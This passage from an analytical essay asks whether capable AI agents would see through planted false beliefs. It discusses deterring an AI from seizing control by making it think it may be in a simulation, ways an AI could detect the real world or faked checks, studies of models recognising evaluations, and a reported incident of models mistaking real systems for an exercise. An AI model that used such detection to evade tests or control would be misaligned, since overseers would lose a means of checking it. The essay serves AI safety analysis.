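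The plan would not require the AI to be sure it is in a simulation. Let *p* be its credence that it is, and suppose seizing control would gain it *G* in the real world and lose it *L* in a simulation, where its creators would punish it. An agent that maximises expected utility will hold back if *pL* is greater than (1 - *p*)*G*. If the gain and the loss are equal, *p* must be above one half. If the loss is a hundred times the gain, a credence of about 0.01 is enough. The developers therefore need to keep *p* above a threshold that depends on the AI's goals and on what it believes its creators would do.

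Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to recognise the real world with great confidence. The real world is large and detailed enough to contain a plausible explanation of how the AI came to exist, and it has far more computing power than the AI needs to run. Its basic laws are simple, whereas the rules of the computer game Minecraft look made up and could not have produced an AI.

The real world also responds to the AI in ways that would be hard to fake. Suppose the AI makes a superhumanly clever trade on the stock market, and people make a billion trades in response over the next day. The operators of a simulation could easily generate a billion stupid trades, but they would find it far harder to work out how intelligent traders would have reacted to a move the operators themselves didn't understand.

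Soares also considers developers who tamper with the AI's checks. They might give it a false memory of having confirmed that its world contained enormous computing power. To guard against this, the AI could use that supposed power to factor a very large number. Finding the factors would take vast computation, but checking them would take only a multiplication. The AI could then make many of its later thoughts and actions depend on the factors, so that wrong ones would cause failures in many places. The developers would have to find and disguise every failure.

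Soares points out that the plan also gives the AI a reason to take such precautions, because to make it doubt the real world, the developers must let it know that they have deceived it before. He thinks that anyone who understood an AI well enough to fake all its checks, and to keep doing so as it grew more capable, could build an AI they didn't need to fool.

Some of these reasons apply less well to an AI that can only exchange text with its operators, since it could not run physical experiments to measure the size of its world. But a language model was trained on text about the real world, including how companies build and test language models, and a simulation would have to be consistent with all of it. That text also describes how companies make their tests realistic, so the model has some reason to suspect that a realistic scene is a test.

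A simulation with no detectable flaws is a harder case. Some defenders of the idea imagine that a future civilisation with superintelligent help will run simulations that no AI inside could distinguish from reality. If there were many such simulations for every real AI in the same position, an AI might reasonably think it was probably in one. That belief would not be a planted falsehood, so the flat-Earth argument gives no reason to expect the AI to abandon it.

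Yudkowsky and Soares reply differently to this possibility. They allow that a superintelligence might worry a little about powerful simulators beyond the physical world, but see no reason for it to think that the simulators would want it to spare humans, since they might equally want the opposite. The AI would have to weigh these remote possibilities against the definite usefulness of the resources that humans control. This reply is about the simulators' preferences, so it could be right even if the AI never found out whether it was in a simulation.

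### Evidence on whether models recognise tests

Yudkowsky and Soares say that current AIs can often tell when somebody is testing them. They cite METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, which found that GPT-5 sometimes reasoned that it was in a test and changed its approach to suit the kind of test. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), a later and more systematic study, gave 12 models records of 413 test sessions and 333 sessions of real use, and asked them which were which. The models rated a randomly chosen test session as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one between 76 and 89 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. In each of the three families of closed commercial models, the newest model did best.

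We would expect that trend if recognising tests improves with general ability. But a model that can rank sessions may still not know whether a particular session is real. In another part of the study, six models judged real coding sessions, and about half of their answers called the sessions tests. The style of the model that produced a session also affected the answers, and all the judges were more likely to treat sessions by Anthropic's Claude models as real.

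Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on what models would notice unprompted, because they asked the models directly. They also had to assume that the models answered honestly. Other researchers have examined models' internals instead. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) reports that models develop internal representations that distinguish tests from real use, although nobody explicitly trained them to do so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found such a distinction in all six models it examined. Neither result shows that the distinction affects what the models do.

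A model might recognise tests by their superficial features without understanding what makes a situation a test. Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to explain their judgements. In the smallest, more than 90 percent of the reasoning relied on format, such as multiple-choice answers, or on details that looked artificial. In models with roughly 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), this fell to around 60 percent, and about 35 percent of the reasoning involved remembering known tests or working out the purpose of the prompt. The shift toward reasoning fits the idea that more capable models rely on more general methods, although remembering a test is closer to looking up an answer. A model's explanation may also differ from the process that produced its judgement.

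These studies examine whether models can recognise a test, but the simulation plan depends on whether an AI can recognise the real world after being told it is in a simulation. An accident at Anthropic provided some evidence about that. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), three models were told that their environment was simulated, and at first they took real systems to be part of the exercise. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) later attributed much of this to biased reasoning. One of the models, Mythos 5, clearly described the evidence as real in about 1 percent of its steps, but fresh copies shown the same evidence piece by piece judged 79 percent of it to be real.

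So a model that is able to recognise the truth can still fail to act on it during a task. It is uncertain whether Mythos 5 sincerely believed it was in a simulation, and Anthropic says it should not have made strong claims about this from the model's own statements. The falsehood also came from the instructions for one task, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with beliefs from training and with much more capable agents. Still, the case should worry anyone who hopes that a belief in simulation would make an AI cautious. Such an AI may hold back if it expects its simulators to punish it, but it may see no harm in going ahead if it thinks nothing around it is real.

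### Connected and isolated falsehoods

The flat-Earth example favours the argument because few facts have so many observable consequences. In *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies*, a 2008 essay also in Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky recognises that other facts have fewer. The gravity of a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, but no astronomer could tell from the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails, because random heat and quantum effects would hide any trace. He concludes that some facts have much stronger links than others, and that some lies are never discovered.

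We can call a falsehood connected if many observations an agent is likely to make would count against it, and isolated if hardly any would. "The Earth is flat" is highly connected. "This penny landed tails yesterday" is isolated if it landed heads, nobody recorded the result and somebody has since spent the penny. In the odds calculation, a connected falsehood gives the agent many factors well above 1, while an isolated one gives it factors very close to 1. Intelligence can help an agent find weak evidence, but it can't recover evidence that no longer exists.

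People can easily misjudge how closely a fact is connected to other facts. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky suggests that a geologist could catch you if you picked up a pebble from a driveway and claimed to have found it on a beach. He then reports a correction from a geologist, who said that most driveway pebbles do come from beaches, so a geologist could not tell those two apart but could recognise a pebble from a mountain. An amateur can therefore overestimate or underestimate how easily an expert would detect a lie.

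The falsehood about the alloy falls between those about the Earth and the penny in how connected it is to other facts. The alloy's behaviour follows from its composition and general laws about hot metals, so an agent that understands materials deeply enough might work out that it will sag. An agent with less understanding would have to see a loaded beam after months of heat. An agent in the factory that makes shelving and never heats anything might see nothing relevant. How connected the falsehood is therefore depends on what the agent knows and does.

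An agent might also discover an isolated falsehood from the way somebody planted it. Thousands of documents about one toss of a penny would look suspicious, even though the claim itself conflicts with nothing. A fair experiment should therefore plant both kinds of falsehood with similar numbers of equally convincing documents. If the flat-Earth argument is right, the results should differ in these ways:

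| Condition | Connected falsehood | Isolated falsehood |
|---|---|---|
| The model is more capable | It holds the falsehood less firmly | It holds the falsehood about as firmly |
| The model reasons for longer about related matters | It more often notices a conflict | It notices little or nothing wrong |
| Researchers ask about neighbouring facts | Its answers conflict with the falsehood, or its predictions get worse | Its answers are as good as before |
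| The model trains further on accurate text about other subjects | The falsehood weakens | The falsehood stays, apart from ordinary forgetting |

Yudkowsky and Soares allow that a current model could sincerely believe in a flat Earth, so finding one would not refute their argument. Stronger evidence against it would be that increasingly capable models held falsehoods connected to their other beliefs as firmly as isolated ones, with no loss of skill elsewhere. Experiments that implant beliefs in language models can therefore test the argument best if they use models of different abilities and give them time to reason.

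## The view that most goals need only part of the truth

Even a very capable agent may never come across evidence against an isolated false belief, and it may have no reason to look for any. Bostrom accepts this, although he expects agents to want many kinds of information. Work in machine learning and economics shows more precisely which false beliefs an agent can hold without doing worse at its goals. Two philosophers, J. Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin, go further and doubt that we can predict much about the means an agent will choose unless we know its goals.

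### Bostrom's qualifications

Bostrom notes that information is worth nothing to an agent if it will never affect the agent's decisions. The agent that only makes shelving was one example. The agent with a furnace would be another if the company already owned a warehouse full of steel beams and the agent would use them whatever a test of the alloy showed.

Bostrom also sees no strong general reason for an agent to make all its credences consistent with each other. Inconsistency poses little risk to an agent that refuses all bets or doesn't expect anyone to exploit it with the bets Omohundro describes, and tolerating it saves the effort of checking for it.

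An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own. This seems less likely to apply to a superintelligent agent, since few advisers could match it. But it might still rely on records of other people's experiments, like the handbooks that misled the factory agent.

Finally, learning takes time and effort, and what an agent has learned takes up storage and processing. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which swims until it finds a suitable rock and then attaches itself permanently. It no longer needs to process much information, so it digests part of its brain. An agent that will never choose another building material could likewise delete what it knows about metals.

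These are reasons for an agent to do without knowledge it has no use for. Bostrom also allows that some agents might prefer ignorance, which is a stronger claim.

### How a false model can choose perfectly

Reinforcement learning trains a system by rewarding it for what it does. Some of these systems learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. Researchers used to train the model to predict what would happen next as accurately as possible, and treated how the system would use it as a separate problem. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) argued that a system with limited capacity should instead use it to model whatever matters for planning.

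A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a value function gives each situation a number, such as the total reward to expect from there on. To evaluate a policy, a planner repeatedly performs a calculation called a Bellman update:

new value of a situation = expected reward now + γ × expected value of the next situation

Here γ is a discount between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent, for a given set of policies and functions, if they yield the same result in every such update, even if they differ in other ways.

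A small change to the factory example illustrates this. Suppose workers can easily jack the beams back into place if they sag overnight. If the agent runs the furnace hot today, it makes 100 parts, but tomorrow's shift has to start by fixing either sagging beams or clogged burners, which are equally likely. Either repair leaves enough time to make 50 parts. If the agent runs the furnace cool, it makes 60 parts today, and tomorrow's shift makes 80.

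An agent that is certain the alloy never sags might expect clogged burners every time. For a two-day plan with no discount, the calculations are as follows:

| | True model | False model |
|---|---|---|
| Run hot | 100 + 0.5 × 50 + 0.5 × 50 = 150 | 100 + 1 × 50 = 150 |
| Run cool | 60 + 80 = 140 | 60 + 80 = 140 |

The false model is wrong about half of the repairs, but it gives the right value for each option, so the agent still makes the right choice. If the agent tracked only output, it would have no reason to revise the model. An agent that also monitored the beams would soon notice the mistake, but correcting it would not increase output.

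The error was harmless only as long as both repairs took equally long. Suppose the company installs a heavier furnace, so that jacking up the beams takes longer and leaves time for only 20 parts. Running hot is now actually worth 100 + 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 50 = 135, so the agent should run the furnace cool. The false model still gives 150, so the agent wrongly runs it hot.

Grimm and colleagues proved a general version of this point. As the set of policies and functions grows, fewer models remain value equivalent to the truth. If the set includes all of them, only the true model remains, or none if the system cannot represent it. They also showed that the model that best fits the observed events may not be value equivalent, even when a value-equivalent model is available. A system with limited capacity can therefore become more accurate overall and make worse decisions.

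Grimm and colleagues trained some models to predict events and others to be value equivalent, and limited the capacity of both. They tested the models on small tasks, such as moving between four rooms and balancing a pole on a cart. Systems that planned with value-equivalent models generally did better, especially when capacity was very limited. The experiments therefore support the principle mainly for systems that can't model everything. A superintelligent agent would have far more capacity, though still not enough to represent the whole world in detail.

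The next year, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021) relaxed the requirement in *Proper Value Equivalence*, so that a model had to give only the correct long-run value of each policy. As a result, many false models can pass the test even when it includes every possible policy. For example, a model could be wrong about the background of an image if the background never affects the reward. Grimm and colleagues proved that the best policy according to any model that passes for every policy is also the best policy in reality.

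That result better supports the view that part of the truth is enough. An agent could consider every possible course of action and still gain nothing by correcting some of its errors. But the proof assumes a single, fixed definition of reward. If the agent later had to pursue a different goal, an error about the background might matter. Other theorems address whether a wider range of goals forces an agent toward the truth.

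In 2021, Grimm and colleagues also connected the principle to MuZero, a DeepMind system that plays games by planning with a model it has learned. They argued that MuZero's training approximately rewards this kind of equivalence, and they modified the training accordingly, which led to a small but significant improvement on Atari games. A language model, by contrast, is pretrained to predict text on every subject, whether or not anyone will use it to make decisions about that subject. Value equivalence describes how much an agent built around such a model needs to know to pursue its goal, but the agent may know much more.

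### Buying accuracy until it stops paying

Grimm and colleagues treat an agent's capacity as fixed and consider how to use it. An economist would also want to know how much accuracy the agent should acquire. Christopher Sims (2003), in *Implications of Rational Inattention*, modelled people who have access to plenty of economic data but can process only a limited amount, which he measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Later versions of the model often subtract an amount from the agent's payoff for each bit, and the agent acquires information until one more bit would be worth less to it than the amount subtracted.

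Suppose the agent has to estimate the temperature of the furnace, and each squared degree of error loses it *w* parts. It pays *c* parts for each bit. If its uncertainty has the usual bell-shaped distribution, the best amount of information leaves it with an error variance of

*c* / (2*w* ln 2)

where ln 2 is about 0.69. If *w* is 1 and a bit costs 139 parts, the agent stops when its typical error is about 10 degrees. If the price falls to 1.39 parts, it continues until its typical error is about 1 degree. It never becomes perfectly accurate while information has a price, and if it starts out more accurate than the formula requires, it buys nothing.

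The model has a less obvious consequence for planted falsehoods. A nearly certain agent has little reason to run a test if the test takes the same oven time whatever the agent believes. But if it pays by the bit, a test whose result it can almost predict is also cheap. With the original payoffs for high and low heat, the figures are as follows:

| Credence that the alloy holds | Value of a perfect test | Information in the result, in bits | Highest price per bit worth paying |
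|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 34 | 0.469 | 72 |
| 0.999 | 0.34 | 0.0114 | 30 |
| 0.999999 | 0.00034 | 0.0000214 | 16 |

The value of the test falls by a factor of 100,000 from the top row to the bottom one, but the price worth paying falls by a factor of less than five. So if an agent's main expense is processing data it already receives, it may have reason to monitor even beliefs it is very sure of. If the main expense is oven time or a trip to a laboratory, a confident agent is much less likely to check. Rational inattention gives no general answer about which expense will matter more to a superintelligent agent.

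### Gallow's randomly chosen desires

With value equivalence and rational inattention, we start with a goal and work out what the agent should know. The convergence thesis is meant to apply when we don't know the goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests it by sampling an agent's desires at random and asking which choices those desires would make rational.

Gallow represents an agent's desires by a number *D(W)* for each possible world *W*, a complete way things might turn out. Higher numbers mean that the world satisfies the agent better. These numbers are the agent's utilities, and it chooses the act with the highest expected utility. The numbers are random and meet three conditions. Each world's number has the same average, is as likely to fall a given distance above that average as below it, and gives no information about any other world's number.

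If the agent has only two acts to choose from, these desires are equally likely to favour either, whatever the acts are. For example, the agent is as likely to refuse a laboratory as to accept it. If it has three or more acts, it is more likely to choose some than others, and Gallow finds three such biases.

The agent tends to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose one act leads to a single world for certain, and each of two others could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. The utility of the certain act is one random number, while the utility of each uncertain act is the average of four such numbers. Averages tend to fall near the middle, so each uncertain act is less likely than the certain one to have the highest utility, and also less likely to have the lowest. If the numbers follow a bell curve, the agent will choose the certain act about 40 percent of the time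 and each of the others about 30 percent.

The agent also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and later take whichever of two prizes it prefers, or change them so that it will certainly take the first prize. The prizes' values to the agent are random, so keeping its desires gives it the better of two random values instead of just one. For the same reason, the agent tends to choose acts that leave it more choices later.

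Gallow finds no such bias toward survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. He thinks cognitive enhancement may leave more to chance, because an agent cannot know in advance what it will choose once it is more intelligent. A preference for later choices is also not the same as a preference for survival. He imagines a game of Russian roulette in which every survivor gets to choose again. An agent with random desires would often play, because the safe option offers no further choices.

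The first bias doesn't favor gathering information. An agent that has tested the alloy knows what will happen, but before the test it doesn't know what the result will be. Suppose it plans to run the furnace hot if the alloy holds and cool if the alloy fails. It is then as uncertain about which of two worlds will result as it would be if it planned to run the furnace hot without a test. A test that sometimes errs leaves slightly more to chance, since the agent can't predict the errors.

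The bias toward more choices does give the agent some reason to seek information. In the furnace example there are eight possible worlds, depending on whether the agent tests the alloy, whether it runs the furnace hot or cool, and whether the alloy holds. Testing lets the agent pick the better heat setting for an alloy that holds and for one that doesn't, instead of using one setting for both. If the value the agent places on each world is drawn at random from a bell curve, the agent will prefer to test about 58 percent of the time when its credence that the alloy holds is 0.5. This falls to about 52 percent at a credence of 0.9 and to barely above 50 percent at 0.999.

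This bias toward information is real but weak, and it almost vanishes for a confident agent. Good's theorem seemed to imply a much stronger one. The bias is weaker here because Gallow's agent may care about anything, including whether it ran a test, and about half the time it prefers the worlds without a test. If the agent instead cares only about how many parts it makes, two worlds with the same number of parts must have the same value to it, and a free test can never make its prospects worse.

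Gallow argues that we should not rule out desires about the acts themselves. For example, an agent that wants to calculate pi might dislike taking time away from its calculations. A defender of convergence can reply that this delay is an ordinary drawback of the kind Good's theorem already excludes. The random sampling is also open to doubt, because training an agent for a task may make it more likely to want to perform that task. Gallow acknowledges this but sets it aside to test Bostrom's argument on its own terms. Tarsney describes Gallow's case as mainly negative, since Gallow finds a lack of support for convergent power-seeking but does not claim to show that agents won't seek power.

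### Sharadin on what it takes to promote a goal

Another way to resist the convergence thesis is to ask what it means for an act to help with a goal. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* starts from the widely accepted idea that an agent has an instrumental reason to do whatever promotes one of its goals. An obvious definition is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely than some baseline, but philosophers have had trouble saying what the baseline is.

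Sharadin uses the example of Artie, who wants a job, to test two definitions of promoting a goal. The first compares each act with doing nothing. If Artie is sure to get the job as long as he does nothing, this definition wrongly implies that doing nothing doesn't promote his goal, because doing nothing can't be better than itself. The second compares each act with not doing it. Suppose Artie is sure to get the job if he writes to the head of department, but if he didn't, he would write to the dean, which would work equally well. This definition implies that writing to the head of department doesn't promote his goal, even though it guarantees success.

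Sharadin's preferred solution is to always name the alternative. Doing one thing rather than another promotes a goal if success is more likely with the first than with the second. Artie promotes his goal by writing to the head of department rather than to the hostile college president, but not by writing to the head rather than to the dean.

He applies this to physical resources. Nearly any goal is easier to achieve with enormous resources than with none, but that should worry us only if an agent has to choose between the two. It would be more worrying if agents had reason to acquire enormous resources rather than moderate ones, but for many goals they don't. A person who wants to buy a stick of gum is as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million.

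Sharadin's detailed argument is about resources, but a similar one applies to accuracy. If an agent wants to keep the furnace standing, testing the alloy promotes that goal when the alternative is using it untested, but not when the alternative is buying a steel known to be safe. And once the agent knows enough to choose the right beam, it gains nothing by learning everything else about the alloy.

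Sharadin mentions a related view, epistemic instrumentalism, on which we have reason to believe what the evidence supports because doing so helps with almost any goal. Even if this is correct, it may not help the factory agent. Nearly all the handbooks list the alloy as safe, so an agent that believes them is already following its evidence. It needs a reason to gather more evidence, and whether it has one depends on what else it could do.

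This argument does little to weaken Good's theorem, which explicitly compares looking at evidence before choosing with choosing at once. But it does undermine the inference from "knowing more is better than knowing nothing" to "an agent will keep trying to know more".

Sharadin also considers a different account, on which an act promotes a goal by making the world match the goal more closely. By that standard, learning about the alloy would not promote the making of parts, since it leaves the number of parts unchanged. But it would also exclude most kinds of preparation. Sharadin notes that the account's supporters usually give probability some role too, which brings back the need to name an alternative.

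### Broad goals and cheap learning

Defenders of convergence can accept most of these points and still expect a superintelligent agent to correct many errors. The gum buyer has a small, short-lived goal, but Bostrom's typical examples are agents that want as much of something as possible. Such an agent will make so many different decisions that most facts about the physical world could become relevant.

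Learning might also take little effort for a superintelligent agent. Bostrom expects resources from space to become much easier to acquire as technology improves. Even an agent that cared only about one small region could then use resources from elsewhere to build computers and work out better ways of using what was inside the region. In the temperature example, reducing the resources needed for each bit of information directly reduced the error.

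Gallow objects that anyone who assumes a superintelligence will face low costs is making an assumption about its desires, because a cost is something the agent doesn't want. He is right that better computers can't make testing attractive to an agent that hates testing. But engineering can reduce the number of parts that a factory loses by running a test, which lowers the cost for an agent that cares only about parts. This reply fails for Gallow's example of an agent that wants to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible, since any time it spends on improving itself delays the milk.

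Sharadin has two answers to the appeal to open-ended goals. First, nobody has shown that most of the goals a superintelligent agent might have are open-ended. Second, even when having more of something would help, trying to get it might not, because the attempt can fail. He would like to have many millions of dollars, for example, but would rather not pursue them. This second point applies less well to information, because ambitious attempts to gain resources can provoke opponents or end in ruin, while an agent that puts a metal sample in an oven risks little more than the oven time. The point applies better to research that needs dangerous experiments or would alarm the people who could shut the agent down.

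Defenders of the general prediction therefore have to assume that the agent's goal depends on enough of the world that most of its errors would sooner or later affect a choice. They also have to assume that the agent cares mainly about results, so that it has little reason to avoid learning when learning takes little away from those results. Critics can block the prediction just by denying that we can assume both things about an agent whose goals we know nothing about. To predict that a particular agent will leave a particular falsehood alone, they need to show either that the falsehood never affects its choices or that correcting it would use up more than the agent expects to gain.

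In practice, we would usually know something about an agent's goals. If a company trains an agent to run factories for decades and rewards it for output, we have some reason to expect the agent to have a broad goal that is mostly about results. That makes the defenders' premises more plausible for this agent, but the prediction then rests on how the company trained it rather than on a thesis about almost all possible goals.

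## The view that some agents do better with ignorance or false signals

Some agents have no reason to run a test because they would gain nothing from it, and others would give something up to avoid learning a fact. An agent might avoid a fact because other people would react to what it learns, because it does not choose by expected utility, or because it wants to stay ignorant for its own sake. These cases fall outside the conditions of Good's theorem, under which free evidence never lowers an agent's expected utility. Other agents want a particular signal, such as a high number on a gauge, and can get it by tampering with the gauge.

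### When others react to what an agent knows

Bostrom notes that formal models of the value of information assume that agents cannot see into each other's minds. If others can tell what an agent knows, they may treat it differently, and the agent may lose more from their reaction than it gains from the information.

Insurance is a simple example. Two farmers each grow a crop worth 100. They know that a blight will destroy exactly one of the crops, and that each is equally likely to be hit. Each farmer's utility is the square root of what they end up with, so they dislike risk. If they agree to share whatever survives, each is certain to get 50, which has a utility of √50, or about 7.07.

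If a forecaster announces which crop will fail before the farmers have made an agreement, the lucky farmer has no reason to share. One farmer ends up with 100 and the other with nothing, so before the announcement each expects a utility of 0.5 × √100 + 0.5 × √0 = 5. Since √25 is also 5, each farmer would give up as much as half of their 50 to keep the forecaster quiet.

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, found this effect in markets, where risk-averse traders would pay an informed outsider not to reveal the future before they trade. The effect is weaker if people can use the news to produce more, as the farmers could if they had time to spray the right field. It disappears once people have made the trades they want, so the farmers can sign an agreement and then listen to the forecast.

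The forecast hurts the farmers because both hear it. If one farmer heard it secretly, she could refuse to share when her own crop was safe and agree to share when it was doomed, for an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7.07, or about 8.5. But if the other farmer knew she had heard it, he would take any offer to share as proof that her crop was doomed, and would refuse. Her expected utility would then be only 5, and she would have done better to let him see her avoid hearing the forecast.

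Ignorance can also protect an agent from threats. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat can influence only someone who learns of it. A blackmailer who knows that the victim never reads messages has no reason to send a threat.

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries that advanced AI systems could have a similar reason to act before they learn about each other. He argues that an agent that chooses entirely by expected consequences will threaten others when it expects them to give in, and will usually give in to credible threats itself. Whichever agent commits first can therefore control the other. His example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed toward each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other must then swerve or crash.

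Suppose winning is worth 1 to a driver, losing is worth -1 and a crash is worth -100. The driver can throw out her wheel at once, or first check whether her opponent has thrown out his. If there is a fixed 10 percent chance that he has, she should check:

- If she checks first, she expects 0.9 × 1 - 0.1 × 1 = 0.8.
- If she commits without checking, she expects 0.9 × 1 - 0.1 × 100 = -9.1.

We would expect this from Good's theorem. But the chance may depend on whether her opponent expects her to check. If he knows that she always checks first, he can throw out his wheel immediately and leave her with -1. If he knows that she never checks and sees that her wheel is gone, he will swerve and she will get 1.

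This is dangerous if both drivers reason this way. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each modify themselves, before they meet, to punish anyone who bullies them. If they have slightly different ideas about which demands are fair, each may treat the other's demands as bullying, and their commitments could lock them into a war. One objection is that a smart agent would foresee this. Kokotajlo replies that the agents would do better as a group if they all learned more first, but each would still gain by committing early. He says he isn't certain that this is a big problem.

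*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 forum post, originally proposed that a superintelligence could resist such pressure by not simulating its opponent until it had made its own commitment. This is a form of strategic ignorance. The post's author later found a potentially fatal flaw in the argument, and now suggests only that the approach might keep a small conflict between commitments from becoming a disaster.

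In all these cases, the agent benefits from what others believe about its knowledge. An agent that could hide its thoughts might read the blackmailer's message and pretend that it hadn't. An agent whose thoughts others can read could not do this, but Bostrom suggests that such agents could make credible commitments by changing their own goals in a way that others can verify. An agent that had verifiably committed itself to ignoring threats could safely read the blackmailer's message, so it would need to stay ignorant only until it had made the commitment.

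People may also prefer that an agent not know something. A customer might give the factory a confidential design only if the agent has never seen a competitor's. The agent then has a reason not to look at the competitor's design, even if doing so would teach it something useful about metals.

### Risk-averse agents and misleading evidence

The farmers dislike risk because each extra unit of crop is worth less to them than the one before. Good's theorem still applies to them when nobody else reacts, because their utilities already reflect this dislike of risk. In *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering*, Buchak (2010) argued that looking for more evidence is sometimes not the rational choice. Her theory allows an agent to be cautious in a further way, by giving extra weight to the worse outcomes of an act, whatever utilities it assigns to them.

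Campbell-Moore and Salow (2019), in *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence*, explain the motivation with a version of a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais. Somebody draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the payment depends on which lottery they chose:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2 to 11 | Tickets 12 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| B | $0 | $2,000 | $1,000 |
| C | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
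| D | $0 | $2,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer A to B because A is safe, but prefer D to C because neither is safe and D may pay more. No assignment of utilities to amounts of money fits both preferences to expected utility theory. A and B pay the same on tickets 12 to 100, as do C and D, so those tickets should not affect either choice. On the other tickets, A pays the same as C, and B pays the same as D.

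Buchak's theory permits both preferences. The agent starts with the utility of an act's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement on it, multiplied by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that much. Expected utility theory uses the probability itself, so the two theories agree if *r*(*x*) = *x*. If *r*(*x*) = *x*², improvements count for less and the worst case matters more.

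The furnace example shows how such an agent could refuse a free test. Low heat is worth 40 for certain. High heat is worth 100 if the alloy holds and -300 if it fails, and the agent has a credence of 0.9 that it will hold. With *r*(*x*) = *x*², high heat is worth

-300 + 0.9² × 400 = 24

so the agent chooses low heat. Now somebody offers a crude test that gives the right answer 65 percent of the time, whether the alloy is good or bad. If the sample passes, the agent's credence will rise to about 0.94. High heat will then be worth about 56, so the agent will switch to it. If the sample fails, it will stay with low heat.

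Before the test, the agent can therefore foresee three outcomes. There is a 58.5 percent chance that a good alloy will pass and it will get 100. There is a 38 percent chance that the sample will fail and it will get 40. And there is a 3.5 percent chance that a bad alloy will pass and the furnace will collapse. The value of taking the test is

-300 + 0.965² × 340 + 0.585² × 60 ≈ 37

This is less than 40, so the agent refuses to look. An agent that maximises expected utility would take the same test, which is worth 3.2 to it.

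The cautious agent worries about misleading evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow call evidence misleading if it leads the agent to an act that turns out worse than what it would have done otherwise, which even true evidence can do. The chance of a helpful result always makes up for the chance of a misleading one if the agent maximises expected utility, but it may not if the agent gives extra weight to the worst case.

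This gives an agent no reason to refuse a conclusive test, because a conclusive test can't mislead. Caution can make such a test more attractive. At a credence of 0.999 that the alloy will hold, a perfect test is worth about 0.68 to the cautious agent, twice its value to an agent that maximises expected utility. Both agents would choose high heat without the test, but the cautious one gives more weight to the small chance of collapse. Buchak's result therefore implies that a cautious agent may avoid weak tests and look for strong ones, not that it will leave a planted falsehood alone.

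The refusal also depends on how the agent plans ahead. Campbell-Moore and Salow assume that the agent predicts its later choices and treats them as fixed. If it could bind itself to a plan, it could decide to run the furnace cool whatever the test showed. The test would then do no harm, but it would also be useless. An AI system that could modify itself might stick to such a plan more easily than a person could.

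Philosophers disagree about whether Buchak's agents are rational. *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, by Buchak, defends them against two critics who hold that only expected utility maximisers are rational. According to Ahmed, in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, Buchak accepts that maximising expected utility is also a rational way to choose. But a prediction about AI requires evidence about which kind of agent training produces. If Omohundro is right that capable systems approach expected utility maximisation, cases like this should become less common.

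Buchak suggested that an agent might have practical reasons to avoid evidence and still have a duty, as an inquirer, to gather it. Campbell-Moore and Salow argue that if her kind of caution is rational, this duty fails too. An agent with this caution that cared only about the accuracy of one of its credences could still prefer to avoid some free evidence, since the evidence might make that credence less accurate.

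Even an agent that maximises expected utility can do worse by looking if its evidence is vague in a certain way. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, gives an example that works like this. A dial has four positions in a circle, numbered 1 to 4, and the agent initially thinks the hand is equally likely to be at each. A glimpse rules out only the position opposite the hand. The agent may bet that the number is odd or that it is even, and either bet gains 4 if right and loses 6 if wrong.

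Without the glimpse, both bets have an expected payoff of -1, so the agent declines them. If the hand is at 2, the glimpse leaves positions 1, 2 and 3. Two of these are odd, so the agent bets on odd and loses 6. The agent also makes the wrong bet and loses 6 at each of the other positions, so a free glimpse that gives it only true information guarantees a loss.

The agent makes this mistake because it does not use all the information it could have about the glimpse. Only position 2 would leave exactly 1, 2 and 3 as possibilities, so an agent that knew how its glimpses worked and exactly what this one had ruled out could infer the true position. A superintelligent agent would probably understand its own sensors well enough to avoid many such mistakes, but it might not always be able to tell exactly what it had observed.

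### Agents that want not to know

People sometimes want ignorance for its own sake. A reader may not want to know how a novel ends, even though nobody would treat her differently if she knew. Bostrom allows that an AI could likewise have a final goal that includes not knowing certain facts.

Good's theorem assumes that information matters only through the choices it leads to. If knowing has a value of its own, positive or negative, we have to include that too. At a credence of 0.9, a perfect test of the alloy is worth 34 units to an agent that maximises expected utility. The agent will still run the test if knowing the result has a disvalue of 10 units, but will refuse if the disvalue is 50. At a credence of 0.999, the test is worth only 0.34 units, so even a slight dislike of knowing is enough to make the agent refuse. A nearly certain agent may therefore leave its error uncorrected because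 of a preference that would hardly affect an agent with more doubt.

Such a preference doesn't make the rest of the agent's world model less accurate, and the agent may need an accurate model to satisfy it. An examiner who wants to mark essays without knowing who wrote them has to know where the names appear. An AI that wanted to avoid reading a particular medical record would need to know which files might contain it.

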